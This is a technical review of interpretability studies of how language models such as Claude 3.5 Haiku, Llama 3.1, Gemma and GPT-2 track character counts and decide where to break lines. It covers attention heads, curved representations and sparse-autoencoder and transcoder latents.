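A single head's output can be ambiguous about how many characters remain, because its attention to the newline rises to a peak and then falls, so the same level of attention can occur on either side of the peak. Gurnee and colleagues found that head 0 produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Its output changes most between 0 and 10 characters and between 15 and 20, and changes little in between, presumably because its attention peaks there. Head 1's output changes most between 10 and 20 characters, and head 2's between 5 and 15, so the heads together can distinguish distances at which head 0's outputs are similar.

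Several heads are needed to make a curve. Each head adds up what it reads from different tokens, weighted by attention, so shifting its attention from other tokens to the newline moves its average output roughly along a straight line. Consistent with this, each boundary head's output is almost one-dimensional. As with the layer-0 heads, the outputs add up to a curve, and the distances are about evenly spaced along it.

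Two principal components capture 92% of the variance for characters remaining, whereas the character count needs six to reach 95%. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller range of characters remaining. They measured only values below 40, and fewer values need fewer dimensions to stay distinguishable.

They tested this two-dimensional subspace the same way as the one for character count. Removing it had a large effect on the model's loss only when the next token was a newline. When they substituted a different number of remaining characters at the end of the aluminum prompt, the probability of a newline changed as expected.

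After the boundary heads run, an ordinary token in the middle of a line holds information about both the character count and the characters remaining, which add up to the line width. This may explain a result in *Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds* (2026), which reproduced the character-count curve in Pythia-2.8B and Llama 3.1 8B. It found that the average activations for each combination of count and width form a two-dimensional surface instead of a single curve. The points where the count equals the width form one edge of the surface, and the study's edge-finding methods detected that edge from the activations.

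Heads with a similar function appear in a different task. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied a model that had to write a sentence of a given length. Three heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt, and their combined output grows smoothly as the sentence approaches that length. Todd and colleagues describe the mechanism as similar to the one for line breaking.

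### How early heads build the count

The character count also comes from heads with different offsets. Each important head in layer 0 attends only to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The attention left on the newline therefore indicates roughly how many tokens have passed, which gives a character count at an average of about 4 characters per token. L0H1, for example, attends to the newline for about four tokens, while it promotes counts of 5 to 20 and suppresses 30 to 80. Once it no longer attends to the newline, it promotes a count of about 40, adjusted down if the tokens it attends to are short and up if they are long. The other heads switch at different points, so their combined output is more precise than that of any one head. Attention heads affect the count about four times as much as the MLPs.

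Because these heads rely on newlines as markers, other markers can disrupt them. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of the heads also attend to "@@", a string that occurs in listings of code changes, where it can make sense to start counting after it. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, the heads divided their attention between it and the newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction, but a few, mainly strings associated with code, badly disrupted the prediction. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention away from the newline also tended to change the prediction more.

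The curve and the ability to break lines also seem to develop together in training. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to predict line breaks at one fixed width. The character-count curve formed fairly abruptly, just as the predictions became accurate. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training, but did more and more damage as the curve formed.

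### From characters remaining to a newline

To decide whether to start a new line, the model still has to compare the space left on the line with the length of the next word. In the latent account, this happens in late latents. Some promote the newline and become active only if the likely next token is too long to fit. One of these is the most influential latent in the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt. Other late latents suppress the newline when the next token just fits.

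About 90% of the way through the model, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two quantities lie in perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature. A newline is correct when the next token is longer than the space left. All such combinations lie on one side of a flat boundary, so a single weighted sum can determine whether to break the line.

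On real text, this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that given one random token that should precede a newline and one that should not, it ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from reducing the activations to three dimensions, and others from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word. The scheme also leaves out words made of several tokens, where the length of the next token is not enough to determine whether the word fits. Gurnee and colleagues believe the model does something more complicated in those cases, but they could not identify what it does.

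### What each account costs

Gurnee and colleagues regard both accounts as true. For the boundary heads, the two are different ways of writing the same attention score, apart from the dictionary's reconstruction error. But they think the latent account breaks the computation into so many pieces that it becomes needlessly hard to understand, a problem they call the "complexity tax".

With ten latents for each quantity, three boundary heads would need 300 fixed factors. The geometric account replaces most of this detail with two curves and one offset per head. After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues used this account to predict correctly that they would find others, because a single head's output would not have enough curvature.

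However, they probably would not have found the curves without the latents, since their first attempt, which used only probes and patching, had failed. They used the pair of latents for the previous line's length and the current count to find the boundary heads and the quantities that the heads compare. They did not know which averages to compute until then.

The geometric method also requires knowing the value of a quantity at every token. A short program can calculate character counts, but the model's plan to write "aluminum" has no such scale, so Gurnee and colleagues relied on latents alone for that part of the computation. They consider the line-breaking study proof that simpler descriptions can exist, and call for methods to find them automatically.

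Bhalla and colleagues trace the difficulty to the design of SAEs. Each latent has a single direction, and training rewards accurate reconstruction but not treating a curve as one object. Researchers can group the latents afterwards, but Bhalla and colleagues consider this a workaround. In Haiku's case, grouping would remove much of the difficulty. If both families were sorted by range, the large factors in a boundary head's table should form a diagonal band, and the band's distance from the main diagonal would give the head's offset.

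## Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2: the search with public sparse autoencoders

Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations or the crosscoder trained on them. In February 2026, Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky of T-Tech repeated parts of the line-breaking study with public models, text and SAEs. Sinii had posted an unfinished draft, *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), a month earlier, but its only result is a PCA plot of Llama 3.1 8B.

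### Seven models on the same wrapped text

T-Tech took 1,000 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The documents originally had no line breaks and filled at least 10 lines when wrapped at 150 characters. Each token's label is its character count.

Some tokenizers have a separate token for a newline, while others merge it with spaces or other characters. To compare models fairly, T-Tech counted any token containing a newline as a newline. At a line break in the wrapped text, a prediction is correct if the most probable next token contains a newline.

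T-Tech then fitted a linear probe for character count at every layer. At the layer with the highest R², they averaged the residual stream for each count and ran PCA on the averages.

| Model | Newline accuracy | Best layer | Probe R² | Typical error (characters) | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 16 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 17 | 95.3% |
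| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 5 | 0.791 | 20 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 22 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 23 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% | 18 | 0.491 | 31 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% | 6 | 0.363 | 35 | 78.8% |

The accuracies for Gemma 3 and GPT-2 are ranges over several model sizes, and T-Tech gives no accuracy for Llama. The typical errors follow from R² if counts are spread evenly from 0 to 149. Guessing the middle of the line every time would give a typical error of 43 characters, compared with about 5 for Haiku.

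Size alone doesn't explain which models can break lines. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, reaches 19.7% accuracy, while Pythia-410m reaches 63.8% with less than a third as many. T-Tech suspects the training data. That is plausible, because Pythia's training set includes emails and court opinions, which often have fixed-width lines, whereas GPT-2 learned from web pages. Size does matter within the Pythia family, where accuracy rises from 36.1% at 160 million parameters to 63.8% at 410 million, then hardly improves in larger models.

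The same gap appears in the average probability each model gives a newline where one belongs, which is 0.05 to 0.10 for GPT-2 models, 0.39 for Pythia-410m and 0.58 for Gemma 2 9B.

These accuracies ignore newlines predicted in the wrong place, so a model that always predicted a newline would score 100%. Todd and colleagues measured such misplaced newlines in Llama 3.1 8B by recording the first newline the model predicted in each line, which came too early 33.9% of the time. Most of these errors were small, but some ranged from 40 to more than 100 characters, and the average error was 32.9 characters when the model had seen only one to three earlier lines. Errors were also larger in wide lines, so T-Tech's width of 150 is a demanding test.

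### Later layers and fewer dimensions than in Haiku

A linear probe on Haiku already reaches an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. In the open models, the best layer is always layer 3 or later, and the median is layer 6. T-Tech concludes that the count usually peaks at a later layer in these models than in Haiku.

Layer numbers are a poor basis for this comparison because the models differ in depth. Layer 5 is about a sixth of the way through Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, and layer 11 is about a quarter of the way through Gemma 2 9B's 42. Anthropic has not published the number of layers in Haiku.

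The layer where a probe works best can also differ from the layer where the count has the most influence. In Gemma 3 4B, the probe works best at layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski likewise found the model's clearest character-count curve at layers 18 and 22, but they report that the character-count subspace has a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5.

A high R² also doesn't guarantee good line breaking. Pythia-160m has an R² of 0.744 but misses nearly two thirds of the newlines. Gemma 3 4B has an R² of only 0.491 but, like every Gemma 3 model in the comparison, predicts at least 63.9% of them. One reason is that the count is only part of the task. Another is that a linear probe can do badly when the count is represented along a strongly bent curve.

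Three components hold at least 93.9% of the variance among the averages in every model except GPT-2, whereas Haiku needs six to reach 95%. As suggested earlier, a less precise count may benefit less from a curve with many bends. The open models fit this idea, because their typical errors are three to seven times Haiku's. The pattern also appears within the open models. Gemma 2 9B has the most precise probe and, apart from GPT-2, the smallest share of variance in three components, though a fourth component raises its share from 93.9% to 97.6%. Gemma 3 4B has the least precise probe of the six and the largest share. Six models are too few to establish the relationship, and nobody has tested it directly.

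In GPT-2, the probe performs poorly and the first three components explain a low share of the variance. The next three add only 2.9 percentage points, leaving about 18% spread thinly over the rest. This pattern looks more like noise in the averages than a curve with many bends.

A large share of variance in a few components doesn't guarantee a smooth curve either. Bassi and Tomar ran the same kind of PCA on bracket depth, the number of brackets still open at a given point. In Gemma 2 2B, a single component held more than 90% of the variance in the middle and later layers. But their similarity plot for layer 8 shows that depth 0 differs from the rest, while depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. A single outlying average can put that much variance in one component. The evidence for character count is better because the stronger models' averages lie in order along a smooth path in T-Tech's plots.

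### How far the curve turns

To describe the path, T-Tech plotted the first two components against each other and measured the angle of each average around the origin. In Llama 3.1 8B, the angle changes by an average of 1.94 degrees per character, and 99.2% of the steps go in the same direction. That share is 97.7% in Qwen3 8B, 80.0% in Gemma 2 9B and only 57.7% in GPT-2, where 50% would mean that steps in the two directions were equally common.

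The curves turn counterclockwise in Llama and Qwen3 and clockwise in the other two models. The direction has no meaning, because PCA doesn't determine the sign of a component and flipping one of the two axes reverses the rotation. T-Tech, however, treats it as a difference between the models.

T-Tech also fitted a straight line to the angles and used its slope to calculate how many characters a full turn would take: 154.7 in Llama, 154.2 in Qwen3, 155.1 in Gemma 2 and 177.1 in GPT-2. The first three are close to the line width of 150, but the average step of 1.94 degrees in Llama implies 186 characters per turn. The results differ because the average step depends only on the first and last angles, while the fitted slope uses all of them, and the curve turns more slowly near its ends.

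The match with the line width could also come from PCA. When averages change smoothly along a range, their principal components tend to be waves, the first covering half a cycle and the second a full cycle. If both waves have the same height, plotting one against the other gives an arch that turns through 270 degrees, or 1.8 degrees per character over a line of 150 characters. T-Tech's straight-line fit would give this arch a period of about 170 characters, even if the model did not use angles.

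Llama's curve is more than such an arch. Todd and colleagues found that its third component rises almost steadily, whereas the third component of an arch from smooth data would be a wave of one and a half cycles. But the period alone is weak evidence for a helix. Measuring it over a different range of counts would help, because the arch's period would change in proportion to the range, while a period built into the model would stay near 155. Todd and colleagues also estimated a period of about 155, but over the same range as T-Tech, so their estimate doesn't test this.

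### Latents with peaks along the line

T-Tech had suitable SAEs for three of the models: Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 9B and an OpenAI collection for GPT-2. For each model, they took the SAE at its best layer, computed each latent's tuning curve over character counts, and ranked the latents by the variance of these curves.

The top-ranked latents include some with a single bump and some that rise or fall steadily. In Llama, the fourth-ranked latent, number 126269, peaks at about 62 characters. In Gemma 2, the fifth-ranked latent, number 44341, peaks at about 69. Across the top 20 latents in each model, the peaks are spread over almost the whole range from 0 to 149.

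T-Tech describes these latents as a "distributed bank of position-tuned features", which resembles Haiku's family of ten, but the evidence for tiling is weaker. A spread of peaks does not show how wide the bumps are or whether there are gaps between them, and even a latent that rises steadily along the whole line has a peak at the end. T-Tech chose 20 as a cut-off, so it is not an estimate of how many latents these dictionaries use for character count. Gurnee and colleagues also required smooth tuning curves, whereas selecting by variance alone can favour irregular ones.

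Bassi and Tomar's results show why regularity matters. In Gemma 2 2B, 15 of their top 20 latents for bracket depth had a peak more than three times the mean, the same test they used for table rows. One of the 15 was for depth 0, and the family also had latents whose activation rose steadily with depth. For the size of numbers, 12 of the top 20 passed, but their tuning curves were erratic and did not form an ordered family.

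Based on their four tasks, Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean tiling appears when the model can compute a quantity from the current token alone, as they think it can for brackets. Haiku is a counterexample because its latents tile the character count, which depends on every token since the last newline.

GPT-2's curves are less clean, and its latents tend to peak near the start or end of the line, which fits its weak probe results. A latent can respond to the start of a line by detecting a recent newline, without counting characters. GPT-2 small does have about fifty latents for token position at layer 0, but the model receives token position as input.

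If the layer-6 SAE was trained on short texts, some of the irregularity could come from the SAE instead of the model. Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 broke down on texts longer than the 128 tokens they were trained on, and a document of ten 150-character lines has around 370 tokens.

T-Tech compared the tuning curves with the automatic labels on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues public SAE latents. A language model writes these labels after reading texts that activate each latent. Many labels sounded plausible but missed the link to position, though T-Tech does not report how many. Gurnee and colleagues had the same difficulty when they read examples for Haiku's latents themselves.

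### Projecting the curve onto the latents' directions

To see whether the selected latents capture the curve, T-Tech projected each average onto the span of the latents' directions, which is the set of all their weighted sums, and plotted the projected averages beside the originals. In Llama and Gemma 2, the original and projected paths nearly overlap in the first five components. Llama's paths differ more in the sixth, but its fourth to sixth components together account for only 0.9% of the variance. GPT-2 has larger gaps between the paths in the middle components.

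This is a weaker test than the one on Haiku. If dᵢ are the latents' decoder directions and μₚ is the average at count p, the projection is

a₁(p) d₁ + a₂(p) d₂ + … + aₖ(p) dₖ

where the weights aᵢ(p) are whatever values bring the sum closest to μₚ. They can be negative, and they can differ completely from the latents' activations. Gurnee and colleagues instead used the activations fᵢ(x) that the encoder produced for each token, so their test could fail if the latents had the right directions but fired at the wrong counts.

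The difference can be large. In the example of eight latents on a circle, suppose we keep only the latents at 0 and 90 degrees. Their directions span the whole plane, so the projection reproduces the circle perfectly. But each latent is active only within 45 degrees of its own angle, so neither is active on half of the circle, and there the reconstruction from their activations contains no information about position.

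The overlap in Llama still clearly shows that the selected latents point along the curve. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so 20 random directions would capture about 0.5% of a typical vector's squared length.

However, the way T-Tech selected them makes some overlap likely. If f̄ᵢ(p) is the average activation of latent i at count p, the average of the full SAE reconstruction is

c + f̄₁(p) d₁ + f̄₂(p) d₂ + …

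with one term for every latent in the dictionary and c for the decoder's offset. As p changes, this average moves furthest along the directions of the latents whose average activations vary most (if the directions have similar lengths), which are the ones that rank highest. An accurate SAE would therefore tend to pass the test, provided that a small number of latents account for most of the variation.

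T-Tech could have run a stronger test without new measurements by multiplying each selected latent's average activations by its decoder direction, summing the results and comparing the sum with the original curve. Because the decoder only adds up directions, this would give the same averages as Gurnee and colleagues' method of rebuilding every token separately. T-Tech reports no such reconstruction, so the evidence from Llama and Gemma 2 concerns the latents' directions more than their activity.

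### Character count or characters remaining?

Every document in T-Tech's dataset has a line width of 150. At each token, then,

characters remaining = 150 − character count

and no measurement on this dataset can separate the two. A probe that predicts the count also predicts the characters remaining, with the same R². PCA finds the same curve for both, with the averages in reverse order. The Llama latent that peaks at 62 characters could instead respond to 88 characters remaining, and the Gemma 2 latent at 69 could respond to 81 remaining.

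Haiku has separate latents for character count and characters remaining, and those for characters remaining appear later in the model. If the open models follow the same order, a probe in a later layer can combine both kinds of information and improve its prediction, even if the representation of the count itself has not changed. A single line width could therefore help explain why the open models' best layers come later.

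Wrapping the same documents to a second width would distinguish latents for character count from latents for characters remaining. At a width of 100, a latent for a count of 62 would still peak at 62, but a latent for 88 characters remaining would peak at a count of 12. Gurnee and colleagues used 28 widths partly for this reason.

T-Tech's write-up could also confuse readers because it sometimes calls the character count "token position" and gives the fitted periods in tokens, although the labels count characters and its plot of Llama's latents has an axis for character count. A period of 155 characters would cover roughly one line, but at four characters per token, 155 tokens would cover about 620 characters, or more than four lines.

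*Boundary Detection for High-Dimensional Point Clouds* did vary the length, using text of different widths, and found a surface in Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-2.8B. Each of T-Tech's curves would be one path across such a surface.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* goes further for a related task in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen gave the model prompts with several random strings of equal length and measured where it predicted the last string would end. They then replaced the activations at the ends of the earlier strings with those from prompts with shorter strings. The model then predicted that the last string would end at roughly the shorter length. It evidently stores a target length at the end of each string, much as Haiku stores the line width at newlines.

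Dunefsky and colleagues also compared the queries and keys of three attention heads in layer 18, for strings of 5 to 49 characters. The queries depend on the current position in the string, the keys depend on the length of an earlier string, and both form curves. In two heads, queries and keys are most similar when position and length are about equal, while the third head responds earlier. The similarities also show ringing. Because length and position vary separately here, these results are better evidence than T-Tech's that an open model compares two curves as Haiku does. But Dunefsky and colleagues used no SAE, so it is still unknown whether the latents that peak at 62 and 69 follow the character count or the space left on the line.

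## Gemma 3 4B: transcoder latents that follow single neurons

T-Tech wrapped all its text to one line width, so the latents it found could follow either the character count or the characters remaining. Shabalin and Piotrowski used eleven widths in their study of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers. They also compared each latent with the neurons in the same layer to see whether any of them responds to the same range of characters.

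In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found many latents that closely match a single neuron. These latents are a minority in every dictionary, but they account for about half of all latent activity in the later layers of most of the models. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), the paper that introduced transcoders, gave little reason to expect such latents, since it describes interpretable latents as typically combining extremely many neurons.

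### Matching a latent to a neuron

A latent's decoder direction is easy to compare with a neuron's output direction, w, by cosine similarity. The input side is harder, because Gemma's gated neurons have two input directions, g and u. A neuron's activation is σ(g·x)(u·x), where σ turns negative inputs into roughly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. When g·x is large and positive, the activation is therefore close to

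(g·x)(u·x) = ¼ [((g + u)·x)² − ((g − u)·x)²]

An input along g + u makes the activation strongly positive, and an input along g − u makes it strongly negative. For example, if g·x is 3, the activation is about 9 when u·x is 3 and about −9 when u·x is −3. If g·x is −3, the activation is close to zero for either value of u·x.

A latent's activation is never negative, so the latent can add its decoder direction but not subtract it. Reproducing a gated neuron therefore takes two latents. One reads g + u and writes w, and the other reads g − u and writes −w. Shabalin and Piotrowski count every neuron as two units, one for each sign, so the 10,240 neurons in each of Gemma 3 4B's MLP layers become 20,480 units.

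They treat a latent as neuron-aligned if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity with the same neuron above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Such matches are very unlikely to be accidental, because the residual stream has 2,560 dimensions and the best match among 20,480 random directions would have a similarity below 0.1.

A latent can meet the threshold and still differ from the neuron, because at a similarity of 0.7 only about half of the squared length of the latent's direction lies along the neuron's. A latent that reads only u can also pass the encoder test. The directions g and u are nearly perpendicular, so if they have equal lengths, such a latent has a similarity of 0.71 with g + u.

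### Looking for bumps in *Pride and Prejudice*

For the line-breaking study, Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* to widths from 30 to 80 characters, in steps of 5, which gave them 14,455 samples. The latents came from Gemma Scope 2, whose transcoders have about 262,000 latents per layer.

They measured latents and neurons slightly differently. A latent's tuning curve is the share of tokens at each character count on which it is active. A neuron's tuning curve is its average activation at each character count, after setting all but the 32 strongest units on each token to zero.

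They kept a tuning curve only if its peak lay between 10 and 70 characters, had a prominence of at least 0.4, and was 8 to 35 characters wide at half its height. Prominence measures how far a peak stands above the dips that separate it from any higher peak.

These conditions exclude latents for the first few characters of a line and for the end of the longest lines. They also exclude latents with very narrow or very broad bumps, and latents that rise or fall steadily, since those peak at one end. Every latent that passes has a bump, so the study can't show how common bumps are compared with other responses to position.

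The width limit makes the latents that pass the filter more likely than T-Tech's to follow the character count rather than the characters remaining. A latent for 20 characters remaining would peak at a count of 10 in lines of width 30 and at a count of 60 in lines of width 80. Averaged over all widths, its curve would spread across about 50 characters and would probably fail the filter. This is less certain near the top of the range, because a count of 70 occurs only at widths of 70, 75 and 80, where the limit is always close.

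### Seven of the eight cleanest latents

Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the eight latents with the cleanest bumps at layer 20. Seven of them follow the tuning curve of a single neuron, with a peak in the same place and a similar width. The correlation between the two curves ranges from 0.44 to 0.98.

These are Spearman correlations, which compare the order of the values and ignore their size. Outside a narrow bump, both curves are near zero and the order of the values is mostly noise. This could explain why two curves with matching peaks can have a correlation as low as 0.44.

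Six of the seven latents also match their neuron's weights. Latent 414 does not, and its bump is sharper than its neuron's.

Similar tuning curves are weak evidence that a latent matches a neuron if their weights are not also similar. The eighth latent, number 52303, has a blunt bump, and 462 neurons have tuning curves that correlate with it at more than 0.7, but none of these neurons is aligned with the latent's encoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that latents like this one may correspond to information spread over several neurons, or may be artifacts of the transcoder's training.

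The match is much less common across the whole model. Of the roughly 8.9 million latents in all 34 layers, 142 pass the filter, and only 27 of those (19%) reach an encoder similarity of 0.6 with a neuron. Most of the 27 are in layers 18 to 26, and none is earlier.

Part of the gap between 19% and seven out of eight comes from the filter, which Shabalin and Piotrowski consider too loose because it accepts blunt bumps as well as sharp ones. The choice of layer also matters, because layer 20 is in the middle of the range where neuron-aligned position latents occur.

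Even 19% is more than one would expect from latents in general, since 8.9% of the layer 22 dictionary passes the 0.6 threshold. However, neuron-aligned latents fire on average more than ten times as often as others. A latent that rarely fires is unlikely to have a curve smooth enough to pass the filter, so the higher share among position latents may partly reflect firing frequency.

### Several latents for one neuron

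The correspondence is not always one to one. Three latents at layer 20 follow neuron 4858:

| Latent | Sign of the neuron | Similarity of weights | Correlation of tuning curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8616 | negative | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 17286 | positive | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 107937 | positive | 0.39 | 0.64 |

Weight similarity is the average of the encoder and decoder similarities. The first two latents are the pair that a gated neuron needs. The third follows the positive side more loosely and is not neuron-aligned.

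At layer 21, two latents match the positive side of one neuron, with similarities of 0.70 and 0.68. Their tuning curves resemble the neuron's but have shifted peaks, so the dictionary divides the line more finely than the neuron does.

Such splitting is rare in this dictionary. At layer 22, the median neuron with any matching latents has two, usually one for each sign.

Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that splitting could also explain why the peaks of Claude 3.5 Haiku's latents cluster, and they say Gurnee and colleagues call this clustering "ringing". But Gurnee and colleagues use the word for the rebound in similarity between distant counts. Splitting a neuron into several latents can't cause that rebound, because the rebound also appears in the average activations, which don't depend on a dictionary.

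Shabalin and Piotrowski offer another reading of the pair at layer 21, in which the neuron and both latents lie on the same curve. They think this may apply more widely, and that latents that change between training runs may tile an underlying manifold. They did not test the idea.

### Does the model itself divide the line?

Sparse dictionary training could have created the separate ranges of Haiku's ten latents. Gemma's six latents at layer 20 that match a neuron in both weights and tuning curve are evidence that some ranges exist in the model itself, since a neuron is part of the network whether or not anyone trains a dictionary on it. Researchers had already found neurons for ranges of token position in OPT, but had not matched them to latents.

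Shabalin and Piotrowski's selection still imposes some sparsity on the neurons' tuning curves. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 in the middle of a line and 3 near both ends, and the 32nd strongest unit on each token has an activation of 4. After the selection, the neuron would appear to switch on only in the middle, although it was active throughout. The selection could make a bump look narrower and more separate than it is, but it would not move the peak.

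At layer 22, the typical neuron-aligned latent fires only about a third as often as its neuron. The edges of the latent's range may therefore come from the transcoder, even when the centre comes from the model.

Other tests in the study suggest that neuron-aligned latents are a more reliable guide to the MLP than other latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22, varying only the random starting weights within each pair. When each transcoder had about 260,000 latents, 89% of the neuron-aligned latents had a close match in the other run, compared with 3% of the other latents.

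They also compared how the transcoder's and the MLP's outputs change in response to small changes in the input. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for its neuron-aligned latents alone, and only about 0.05 for the remaining latents.

However, the 81% of peaked latents that are not neuron-aligned should not be dismissed yet. The Gemma Scope transcoders use a JumpReLU, and in the JumpReLU transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained, about 67,000 latents recurred between runs but only about 13,000 were neuron-aligned, so at least 80% of the recurring latents were not neuron-aligned. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open what these latents represent, and they did not check whether the position latents recur.

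The share of aligned latents also depends on how the encoder is initialized. Starting each encoder row near a neuron's direction instead of a random one raised the share of latents with an encoder similarity above 0.5 from 11% to 92%, with little effect on the final loss. A low share may therefore mean that training failed to find a neuron's direction, while a high share after such a start partly reflects the initialization.

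### What a study of neurons leaves out

A transcoder describes one MLP layer, which can't add up the lengths of earlier tokens by itself. A neuron at layer 20 that responds to 40 characters must therefore read a count that attention heads helped write into the residual stream. The neuron's bump doesn't explain how the model obtained that count.

This limits how far the result applies to Haiku, where attention heads do most of the early counting. Haiku's latents also come from a crosscoder and appear in much earlier layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not look for neuron-aligned latents in crosscoders or residual-stream SAEs.

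They examined two public transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, whose latents write to several layers, as a crosscoder's do. Latents that sent more of their output to later layers tended to have encoders that looked less like a neuron's, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers. If crosscoders behave similarly, Haiku's latents may be less likely than Gemma's to match single neurons, but nobody outside Anthropic can check.

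There is also little evidence that Gemma uses its position neurons to break lines. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that removing neurons in layers 18 to 26 makes newline predictions slightly less accurate, but they give no figures.

Their evidence for addition in Llama 3.1 8B is much stronger. Removing 87 latents at layer 18 reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 closely aligned with neurons reduced it to 75.2%, while removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. A similar experiment on the 142 position latents would show whether the neuron-aligned ones matter more for line breaking too.

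### A curve that appears late

Shabalin and Piotrowski concentrated on layers 18 to 26 because of the shape of the position manifold. They averaged activations at each character count and plotted the first three principal components for six layers. In the early layers, the averages lie roughly along a line that is compressed at one end, so many counts are hard to tell apart. At layers 18 and 22, they form a smooth spiral like Haiku's. By layer 26, the curve has extra grooves, which Shabalin and Piotrowski think may be higher-frequency waves.

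The spiral and the neurons with clear bumps appear well after layers 0 to 5. The character-count subspace has a stronger causal effect in those layers, even though the curve is least distinct there.

One possible explanation is that later layers use the early count to compute other quantities, such as the characters remaining. Removing the count early would disrupt everything that depends on it. By layer 18, the model may have stored the results elsewhere, so removing the count would do less damage. This would fit the small effect of removing neurons in layers 18 to 26, but it would not explain the purpose of the late spiral. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not investigate it.

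Llama 3.1 8B shows no such separation. Linear probes read the count best at layer 5, and removing the count there disrupts line breaking. When Todd and colleagues trained the model towards an ideal helix, they tried layers 3 to 7 as the target, and layer 5 gave the lowest error. They did not try any layer as late as the one with Gemma's spiral, so a second useful layer could exist.

It is also unclear what the plots of Gemma's curve show. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe them in the text as projections of the average residual stream, but in the caption as projections of average neuron activations, with only the strongest neurons on each token included. If the caption is right, a smooth curve at layer 18 could simply reflect the peaked neurons that appear there, so it would not be separate evidence that the residual stream represents the count more clearly at that depth.

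The title above the plots also refers to the residual stream, so the caption is probably wrong. T-Tech's linear probes on Gemma 3 4B's residual stream also worked best at layer 18, which supports this reading.

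## Gemma 2 2B: latents that rise or fall steadily with position

Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only tuning curves with a clear bump, so their search could not find latents that rise or fall along the whole line. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues looked for such latents in Gemma 2 2B, an earlier and smaller Google model. They considered only dense latents, those active on more than 10% of tokens.

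Sun and colleagues argue that many dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, carry real information, including position. Dense latents had a poor reputation because an SAE is supposed to describe each token with a few specific latents, and one that fires on a third of all tokens is hard to label from examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, for instance, described frequently active latents as not very interpretable.

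### Sentences, paragraphs and contexts

The latents come from Gemma Scope, whose SAEs for this model have about 16,000 latents per layer. Sun and colleagues distinguish three kinds of position latent, which track distance from the start of the input (context-tracking), the paragraph (paragraph-tracking) or the sentence (sentence-tracking).

To find these latents, the researchers ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each through the model. For every dense latent, they computed the dot product of each token's residual stream vector with the latent's decoder direction. They compared these dot products with the token's distance from the start of the input, from the last newline and from the last full stop.

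Sun and colleagues used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the projection always rises with distance and −1 if it always falls. They counted a latent as a position latent if its correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4. This is a modest requirement, since a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to only 16% of the variance in the ranks. They chose this threshold because the position latents stood out from the rest in their plots.

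Sentence-tracking and paragraph-tracking latents are prominent before layer 10 of 26, while context-tracking latents appear throughout the model. Layer 5 has examples of all three: latent 4341 for sentences, 8680 for paragraphs and 697 for the context. Sun and colleagues think it makes sense for such latents to be dense, because position matters on every token. To predict a full stop, for example, a model needs to track how long the sentence has run.

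The sentence and paragraph kinds overlap. Full stops and newlines tend to occur together, so latents that correlate strongly with distance from one also correlate strongly with distance from the other. In their overview of the layers, the researchers classed latents that passed both tests as sentence latents.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the direction of latent 8680 follows real paragraph breaks, and that the last newline is only a stand-in for these. When they added newlines to a passage purely as formatting, the latent's pattern did not change. A character count like the one in Haiku would have restarted at each added newline. The published check covers a single latent, and how the model tells the two kinds of newline apart is unknown. The model could use the fact that a formatting newline can fall in the middle of a sentence.

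### Two latents for one straight line

Dense latents tend to come in antipodal pairs, meaning two latents with nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measured this with a score for each latent i:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of [cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)]

Here e is a latent's encoder row and d is its decoder direction. If both cosines are close to −1, their product is close to 1. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the researchers found no such pairs. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The same tendency appears in GPT-2 and in TopK SAEs.

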